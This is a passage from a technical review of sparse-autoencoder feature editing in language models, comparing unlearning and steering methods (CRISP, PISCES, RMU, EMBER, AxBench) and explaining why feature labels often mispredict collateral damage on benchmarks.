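| ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 27.8 | 40.5 |
| RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 27.8 | 48.8 |
| CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 29.7 | 54.5 |

CRISP lowered Llama's score on harmless biology by 2.7 points, while RMU lowered it by 9.1. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings per method, so careless tuning of RMU is unlikely to explain the difference. CRISP was less impressive on cyber knowledge in Llama. It reduced that knowledge by 4.3 points more than RMU did, but it also lowered the MMLU score by 2.3 points, while RMU didn't lower it at all. Both methods made answers about biology less fluent, with the average grade falling from 1.24 out of 2 to 0.77 with CRISP and 0.56 with RMU.

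Some of the suppressed features had misleading labels. In Gemma, a feature labelled "flowers" was also active on text about viral replication, and one labelled "financial crises" was also active on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing these features might make the model worse at handling text about flowers or finance, but none of the reported tests covered that.

PISCES, from Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, edits the weights directly, without training. It takes the fixed vector $v_i$ that each feed-forward neuron writes to the residual stream and passes it through the SAE, as if it were an activation, to find which vectors contain features of the target concept. If feature $f$ has strength $m_f^i$ in $v_i$, and $\hat{m}_f$ is its highest strength in any neuron's vector, PISCES edits the vectors with

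$$m_f^i \geq \tau\,\hat{m}_f.$$

It sets the feature's strength to $-\mu\hat{m}_f$, reconstructs the vector with the decoder and puts the result back into the model. The parameter $\tau$ controls how many vectors change, and $\mu$ controls how strongly they change. The edit needs no separate trigger, because a changed vector has an effect only when its neuron is active.

PISCES projects each feature's decoder direction onto the vocabulary logits and looks for features that strongly promote or suppress words about the concept. A person then checks the list. This method is closer to the output scores that Arad and colleagues recommend for steering than to a count of the tokens that activate a feature. However, it doesn't test whether related subjects depend on the same features.

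Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts, including Harry Potter, golf and uranium. Gemma-2-2B kept 14.3% of its original accuracy on the erased concept and 84.1% on similar subjects after PISCES, compared with 21.8% and 77.2% after RMU. Llama-3.1-8B kept 7.7% and 87.6% after PISCES, and 8.3% and 86.7% after RMU. The Llama differences are much smaller than the margins of error, which are about five points for similar subjects. The paper's claim of up to 31% better specificity comes from a comparison with ELM on Gemma.

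### Random features and random directions

The most direct test of feature choice replaces the chosen features with random ones and leaves the rest of the edit unchanged. Farrell and colleagues did this for clamping. They still used the biology features as detectors, but each time one became active, they clamped a random feature instead. In Gemma-2-2B, the model forgot much less and the loss on web text rose more. In the older Gemma-2B, the random features worked as well as the biology features. The two models' SAEs were also trained differently, so it is hard to tell whether the models or the SAEs caused the different results.

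Seo and Kim, whose audit of LLaDA adapts SSPU's feature selection, provide a more thorough control. At the strong setting described earlier, the chosen features removed more cyber knowledge than random directions but did more damage. They later ran a gentler version with three training seeds:

| Directions suppressed | Hazardous cyber, % | MMLU, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 43.0 | 64.6 |
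| Chosen features | 41.2 | 63.6 |
| Random features from the same SAE | 42.5 | 63.6 |
| Random directions | 41.1 | 63.5 |

The chosen features beat random features from the same dictionary, but random directions with no connection to the SAE did just as well as the chosen features. Anyone who tested only against random features would have concluded that the selection worked. Unlike Seo and Kim's edit, SSPU pushes activations towards unrelated features and restricts the weight changes, so their result doesn't show that SSPU fails, but it does show that SSPU needs to be tested against random directions.

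The ranking of the selected features may not matter, even when the choice of features does. Hatua and colleagues suppress each selected feature by an amount that depends on how strongly it favours the forget set. *ClasSAE* (2026) tests a similar form of graded suppression on a classifier by shuffling the scores among the selected features. With a standard JumpReLU SAE, the edit still worked after shuffling, so the selected features were largely interchangeable. The scores mattered much more in an SAE trained to align its features with the classes.

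*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) separates the effect of an edit's location from the effect of its direction. Its method, EMBER, edits the embeddings of a few tokens, which are the vectors with which the model starts processing each token. EMBER splits embeddings into sparse directions by matrix factorisation, without an SAE, and subtracts the directions related to the concept being removed. On Llama-3.1-8B, this clearly removed more of the concept than adding random noise to the same tokens. Accuracy on the concept fell from 84.4% to 45.8% with EMBER and to 76.9% with noise. EMBER also did more collateral damage, lowering accuracy on similar subjects from 92.4% to 85.4%, while noise lowered it to 90.6%.

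### Comparisons with methods that use no SAE

Suslik and colleagues also compared CRISP with RMU on 18 concepts, using multiple-choice questions. They left PISCES out of the main comparison because it mainly suppresses open-ended answers.

| Accuracy, % | Gemma-2-2B: concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B: concept | Similar subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.3 | 89.2 | 54.2 | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 |
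| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 52.6 | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 50.3 | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 53.2 | 26.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 |
| RMU with EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 51.8 | 22.2 | 81.6 | 62.0 |

On Gemma, CRISP removed more of the targeted knowledge than RMU and did about the same damage to knowledge of similar subjects. On Llama, RMU scored better on all three measures, although CRISP had been clearly ahead on the same family of models in the CRISP paper's biology test. Adding EMBER improved both methods, and their results on Gemma were then close.

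The retained text may explain why CRISP did worse here. Ashuach and colleagues used general biology text in their biology test, so CRISP would not have selected features that harmless biology also uses. Suslik and colleagues used random sentences from Wikipedia, and CRISP lost 16 to 18 points on similar subjects. The tests also differed in their subjects and questions, so this is only a plausible explanation, but a developer can easily act on it by including harmless text on subjects close to the target in the retained text.

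Methods without an SAE can also do little damage to knowledge close to the target. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) trains the model to give safe replies while restricting the weight update to directions that retained inputs hardly use. The model's accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.6% to 27.3%. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 57.7% to 56.5%, and its accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to biology fell from 64.9% to 63.9%. Removing cyber knowledge lowered accuracy on the MMLU subjects closest to cybersecurity by three points.

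The paper's comparison with other methods is less informative. Its RMU model scored only 23% on MMLU, which is about chance, whereas Li and colleagues' RMU models lost only one or two points. The comparison also includes no SAE method. Still, a loss of one point on neighbouring subjects is in the same range as CRISP's losses of 0.8 and 2.7 points on harmless biology, so low damage near the target isn't by itself evidence that SAE features are useful.

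### From gentler edits to forecasts

These selection rules classify features as safe or unsafe to change, but none of them predicts how much performance the model will lose in each subject. The researchers then measure a few retained abilities. A method can do well on those because of its trigger, its retained text or its settings, even if its features poorly predict which abilities the edit will damage.

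Gur-Arieh and colleagues come closest to a forecast, in an analysis of PISCES on Gemma. MMLU accuracy fell more when the erased concept had more selected features, with a correlation of −0.64 between the number of features and the score after editing. Erasure also worked better when the features matched the concept well, as for golf and baseball, than when they didn't, as for uranium. A developer could know both the number of features and how well they match before editing. But the analysis covered only eleven concepts, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues present these patterns as the most prominent among several they examined. They suggest that errors from reconstructing more vectors cause the MMLU losses. If so, the number of features mainly reflects the size of the edit and can't be used to predict which subjects it will damage.

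Such a relation may not hold for another dictionary. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that, of its tests of SAEs, the unlearning test was the most sensitive to the SAE's type, sparsity and amount of training data.

When Seo and Kim suppressed features chosen for cyberattacks at the strong setting, accuracy on hazardous chemistry also fell, from about 45.8% to 40.4%. Using random directions instead left it at 46.1%. There was no obvious reason to expect damage to chemistry. Checking how active the chosen features were on chemistry questions might have revealed the risk beforehand, but Seo and Kim did not use those questions to select features.

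A direct test would be easy to add to experiments like these. Ashuach and colleagues, for example, already had hundreds of edited models and an MMLU test with questions from all 57 subjects. Before each edit, they could have ranked the subjects by how much the model's answers relied on the features they were about to suppress. They could then have compared this ranking, and one based on text similarity, with the actual drops in accuracy.

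## Cases where feature-based expectations were wrong

The drop in chemistry performance in Seo and Kim's experiment was a surprise, and other experiments have produced similar surprises. In some, an edit did much more damage than the feature's label or activity suggested, and in at least one it did less.

### Refusal features and unrelated benchmarks

Clamping a refusal feature to a high value should make a model refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. From the label alone, one would not expect the model to also get worse at maths. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tested this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They took the features that were active while the model refused one unsafe request, fewer than 100 in all, and tested which of them increased refusals when clamped. Feature 22373 had the strongest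 effect. Clamping it to 10 raised the refusal rate for unsafe prompts from 58.3% to 90.7%, but also raised the rate for safe prompts from 6.0% to 40.6%.

The table shows accuracy on three benchmarks that have nothing to do with refusal. Feature 20528 is another refusal feature.

| Setting | MMLU, % | TruthfulQA, % | GSM8K (maths), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.8 | 65.0 | 82.5 |
| Written instruction to consider safety | 68.0 | 67.2 | 83.5 |
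| Feature 22373 at 10 | 58.6 | 60.1 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 36.0 | 53.8 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 57.5 | 55.2 | 76.9 |
| Both features at 4 | 65.8 | 66.0 | 84.5 |
| Both features at 6 | 61.7 | 61.8 | 81.7 |
| Both features at 12 | 26.0 | 53.2 | 8.3 |

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on any of the benchmarks, so refusals don't explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy fell in every broad category of MMLU, including maths, and the model chose answer C much more often than any other, which is a sign of general breakdown. If a model gives the same letter whatever the question, its scores in all subjects move towards 25%, and a forecast that ranks subjects by expected damage becomes useless.

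The damage wasn't specific to the refusal feature. Clamping a feature for Western philosophy lowered some scores more than clamping the refusal feature did, and caused the model to output the false statement that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. In Llama 3.1 8B, clamping a refusal feature to 2.5 lowered MMLU accuracy by 8.9 points and GSM8K accuracy by 18.2 points.

Feature overlap would have predicted the damage poorly here because the clamp applied whether or not the text activated the feature. Clamping a feature of strength $f$ to $c$ moves the activation by $c - f$ along the feature's decoder direction. With $c = 10$, a maths question that doesn't activate the feature ($f = 0$) is moved by 10, while a text that already activates it at strength 8 is moved by only 2. Ranking by overlap would put the second text at greater risk, although the edit changes its activations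 less.

Running a few hundred MMLU questions at the planned clamp value, or counting the answer letters, would have revealed the problem. A developer could also push the model equally far in a random direction to check whether the chosen feature is responsible.

### Bias features with effects on other subjects

Anthropic's researchers had already made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying a feature that responds to mentions of it. *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering with 29 features related to social bias and political ideology had equally predictable effects. The researchers steered with each feature at strengths from −20 to 20 and measured general ability with MMLU and PubMedQA, a test of biomedical questions.

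General ability stayed fairly stable at strengths between −5 and 5 for all 29 features, then dropped sharply outside that range. The shared range suggests that strength matters more than the choice of feature, as Soo and colleagues found when they compared steering methods. But the Phi-3 results are a reason for caution, because clamping one refusal feature to 12 lowered the MMLU score by 33 points, while clamping the other to the same value lowered it by 11.

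Even within the safe range, some effects fell outside the domain that the label suggested:

| Feature, steered from −5 to 5 | Expected effect | Measured effects |
|---|---|---|
| Gender bias awareness | A change in gender bias | Gender bias up 10%, age bias up 13% |
| Pro-life and anti-abortion stance | More anti-abortion answers | Anti-abortion answers up 50%, anti-immigration answers up 21.6% |
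| Immigration-specific feature | A change in answers on immigration | Anti-immigration answers changed by 3.9% |

The anti-abortion feature had more than five times as much influence on answers about immigration as the feature that was supposed to be about immigration. The anti-abortion feature didn't appear to be active on text about immigration, so a forecast from shared activity would have missed the effect. Anthropic suggests that the concepts may be correlated inside the model. Someone who knows American politics might well have guessed this side effect from the label, since the two opinions often go together, but the effect on age bias is harder to explain.

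The increase in gender bias was also surprising, because a feature for awareness of bias might be expected to reduce it. The researchers think the steered model may have overemphasised gender in its answers. By contrast, a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" did roughly what its label suggests. At a strength of 5, it lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, while accuracy on the bias test held steady.

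These measurements are somewhat noisy because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also studied only 29 features out of millions, and steered the model both while it processed the question and while it generated the answer. In a small comparison, written instructions had side effects of about the same size on the same political topics, so such effects aren't unique to SAE features.

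MMLU could not have revealed these changes, because they happened at steering strengths where MMLU scores hardly moved. Running every bias test on every steered feature, including tests that seemed irrelevant to that feature, revealed them.

### A French feature that left French comprehension intact

A forecast can also overestimate damage. Suppose an edit suppresses a feature that is active almost only on French text. That feature will be active on any test in French, so both its label and the overlap between the test and the edit suggest that the model will lose French altogether.

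*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that ablating one French feature in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's ability to write French but left its ability to understand French and its MMLU accuracy intact. The paper concludes that such interventions change a model's output but not its knowledge.

An earlier experiment fits this explanation. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) looked for features in Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B that were much more active in Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French than in English. Changing one feature at one layer switched the output language with up to 90% success and kept the meaning. So a feature that seems to represent a language may mainly control which language the model writes in.

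The MMLU result is weaker evidence than the comprehension result, because MMLU is an English exam and a model could do well on it without knowing French. The finding covers only one feature, so suppressing many French features at once could still damage comprehension. Farrell and colleagues saw something similar when they ablated a biology feature and the model still answered the question.

Testing reading, writing and translation separately is useful for developers, because a test that only asks the model to write French would make it look as if the model had unlearned the language. Separate tests matter more for dangerous knowledge, because a model that no longer gives an answer may still be able to recognise or use it.

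### Simpler methods on AxBench

If labels are reliable, steering with a feature labelled "baseball" should make a model write about baseball. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AxBench* for 500 concepts taken from SAE labels, at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each answer is graded from 0 to 2 on concept, instruction-following and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that is about baseball but ignores the question scores 0.

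| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a steering direction trained on examples | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.157 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to forecasting. Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to find the feature whose activity best separated texts with a concept from texts without it. Choosing features this way raised the probability of ranking a text with the concept above one without it from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance. But steering with the chosen features worked no better, so knowing what activates a feature evidently isn't enough to know what it does.

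Stronger steering also lowered the instruction-following grade for every method tested at varying strengths, so any strong steering causes some collateral damage. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, which compares Goodfire's automatic feature steering with prompting, likewise reports that steered text was hard to keep coherent.

Wu and colleagues partly blamed the automatic labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. Arad and colleagues instead blamed the choice of features, and got better results by filtering features by their effect on the output. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the gain came mostly from a very strict filter. Requiring an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546, while requiring 0.01 raised it only to 0.338.

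In a later reply, *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) improved the labels by matching features to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag such as "baseball" if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in posts with that tag and rarely active in other posts. They dropped features with almost no effect on the output, then kept the 50 best matches from each site. On several sites, steering with these features scored about the same as the LoRA result from AxBench, but below prompting.

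The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used different concepts. Their own concepts seem to have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them. They also kept only the best-matched features, whereas the AxBench methods had to attempt every concept.

Jørgensen and Hansen's most interesting result is that filtering features by their output effects made little difference. Features chosen only for what activated them still steered well, and better than random features even when both groups kept their original labels. So a careful enough label can predict a feature's main effect. This helps less with predicting collateral damage, because a developer needs to know the effects of all the features an edit disturbs, including those that match no tag. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as a controlled form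 of damage, which makes it less useful in production.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether SAEs could beat simpler methods on a practical task: detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised in ways that didn't appear in the training data. They expected a detector built from a few features to cope well with new kinds of request, because it would have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

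Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features were expected to detect harmful requests in new data better than a linear probe, which is a single direction trained on the model's raw activations. Instead, the probe did better, separating harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly even in the new data. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A detector using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on the new data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

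In one control, they trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. This lowered the probe's score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) by 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.048 on new data. The reconstruction had lost information that the probe needed, but the loss was hardly visible on familiar data. A developer could run the same comparison on each evaluation set before trusting a forecast for it.

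Smith and colleagues still saw some use for SAEs, whose features helped them notice that only their harmless examples contained questions, a difference that a detector could have exploited. They also acknowledge that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary could do badly. But their negative result and similar ones elsewhere led the team to lower the priority of basic SAE research.

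*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reported similar results. According to Smith and colleagues, SAE probes rarely beat ordinary probes in those tests, and did so mainly when many of the labels were wrong or there was little data. Kantamneni and colleagues also used simpler methods to find flaws in datasets as successfully as SAEs did. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they describe repeatedly seeing early gains for SAEs disappear once they had found a strong baseline.

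Smith and colleagues cite one partial exception. Anthropic researchers found a slight advantage for SAE features in detecting biology-related misuse, where the evidence was spread throughout a prompt. The advantage came from using each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method can beat a probe that reads a single token but doesn't consistently beat probes that use attention to combine evidence from many tokens.

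All these tests start with a known concept and labelled examples, which suits a probe. A developer looking for unexpected damage has neither, so the results don't show whether features can help the developer decide which subjects to check. Anyone who claims that the features are necessary still has to account for these results.

### Causes and checks

The table lists the main causes of these wrong expectations, with a way to recognise and correct each.

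| Cause | Visible sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The label describes inputs, not effects | The edit changes answers on texts that don't activate the feature | Measure a small push on every evaluation set |
| The edit is too strong for a first-order estimate | Damage grows faster than the strength of the edit | Test several strengths, including the planned one |
| Later layers compensate | Damage is smaller than the feature's direct effect suggests | Run the whole model and grade full answers |
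| The dictionary misses information | A probe does worse on the reconstruction than on the activations | Add a forecast from the raw activations |

The gap between activity and effect has a simple mathematical source. Let $b$ be a feature's strength on a token and $s$ the rise in loss for each unit of strength removed. To first order, the average damage from an ablation is

$$\mathbb{E}[b\,s] = \mathbb{E}[b]\,\mathbb{E}[s] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, s).$$

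A score based on average activity can reflect only the first term on the right. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) points out that the covariance can be positive or negative, and can be the larger term when a feature is rarely active.

Multiplying a feature's average strength by its average $s$ can predict a rise in loss when the loss actually falls. Suppose a feature is active on one token in ten, with strength 10. On that token $s$ is −0.03, so removing the feature lowers the loss, and on the other nine $s$ is 0.02. The average strength is 1 and the average $s$ is 0.015, so multiplying the averages predicts that the loss will rise by 0.015. It actually falls by an average of 0.03. Multiplying on each token before averaging, as recommended earlier, avoids this mistake. In steering experiments, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature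 Selection* (2026) found that picking the features with the highest activity scores gave worse results than some other choices.

The Phi-3 results show how quickly an estimate based on a weak edit can fail as the edit gets stronger. With both refusal features clamped to 4, MMLU accuracy fell by 3.0 points. If damage grew in proportion to the clamp, the loss would be 4.5 points at 6 and 9.0 points at 12. The measured losses were 7.1 and 42.8 points. GSM8K accuracy rose by two points at 4, so a proportional change would be a gain of about six points at 12, but accuracy fell by 74 points.

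Part of the problem is that accuracy can miss early damage. An answer changes only when another option overtakes it, so a clamp can shrink the right answer's lead long before accuracy changes. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits and a clamp of 4 reduces the lead to 2. Accuracy is unchanged, but at the same rate the lead will be gone at a clamp of 12. Measuring the lead at low clamp strengths therefore gives an earlier warning than measuring accuracy.

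Compensation by later layers causes errors in the other direction. Some of this compensation is automatic, because models rescale their activations before each layer processes them. For example, a state might have components 4 and 3, where the first supports the right answer and one feature contributes 2 of the 4. The state's length is 5, so rescaling it to length 1 makes the first component 0.80. Removing the feature leaves components 2 and 3, with a length of 3.61, and rescaling makes the first component 0.55. A forecast that keeps the old scale puts it at 0.40, which overestimates the drop as 0.40 instead of 0.25. A gradient that includes the rescaling predicts a drop of 0.14, which is too low because the edit is large.

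*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that other parts of the model can also compensate for an ablated component. In a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name, ablating the attention heads that supply the name activates backup heads and weakens heads that had opposed the name. In Chinchilla 7B, researchers saw later layers offset the removal of earlier ones and called this the Hydra effect. Other work traced part of the recovery to rescaling and part to a small number of neurons.

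*Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later layers already counteract a feature's effect in the unedited model, before any damage. If this holds generally, a developer could measure some of the compensation before an edit by making small changes to the feature and recording how later layers respond. Measuring only the feature's direct effect on the logits would miss the compensation, because that effect skips those layers.

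Models sometimes recover in the middle of an answer too. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to steer models away from the subject of a question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupted itself with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returned to the subject while the steering continued. It explicitly recovered in this way at a rate of only 3.8%, and smaller models did so even less often. They identified 26 features that seem to be involved, and ablating these reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%. A damage measure taken at a single token, like Duan's, would record the disturbance but not the recovery.
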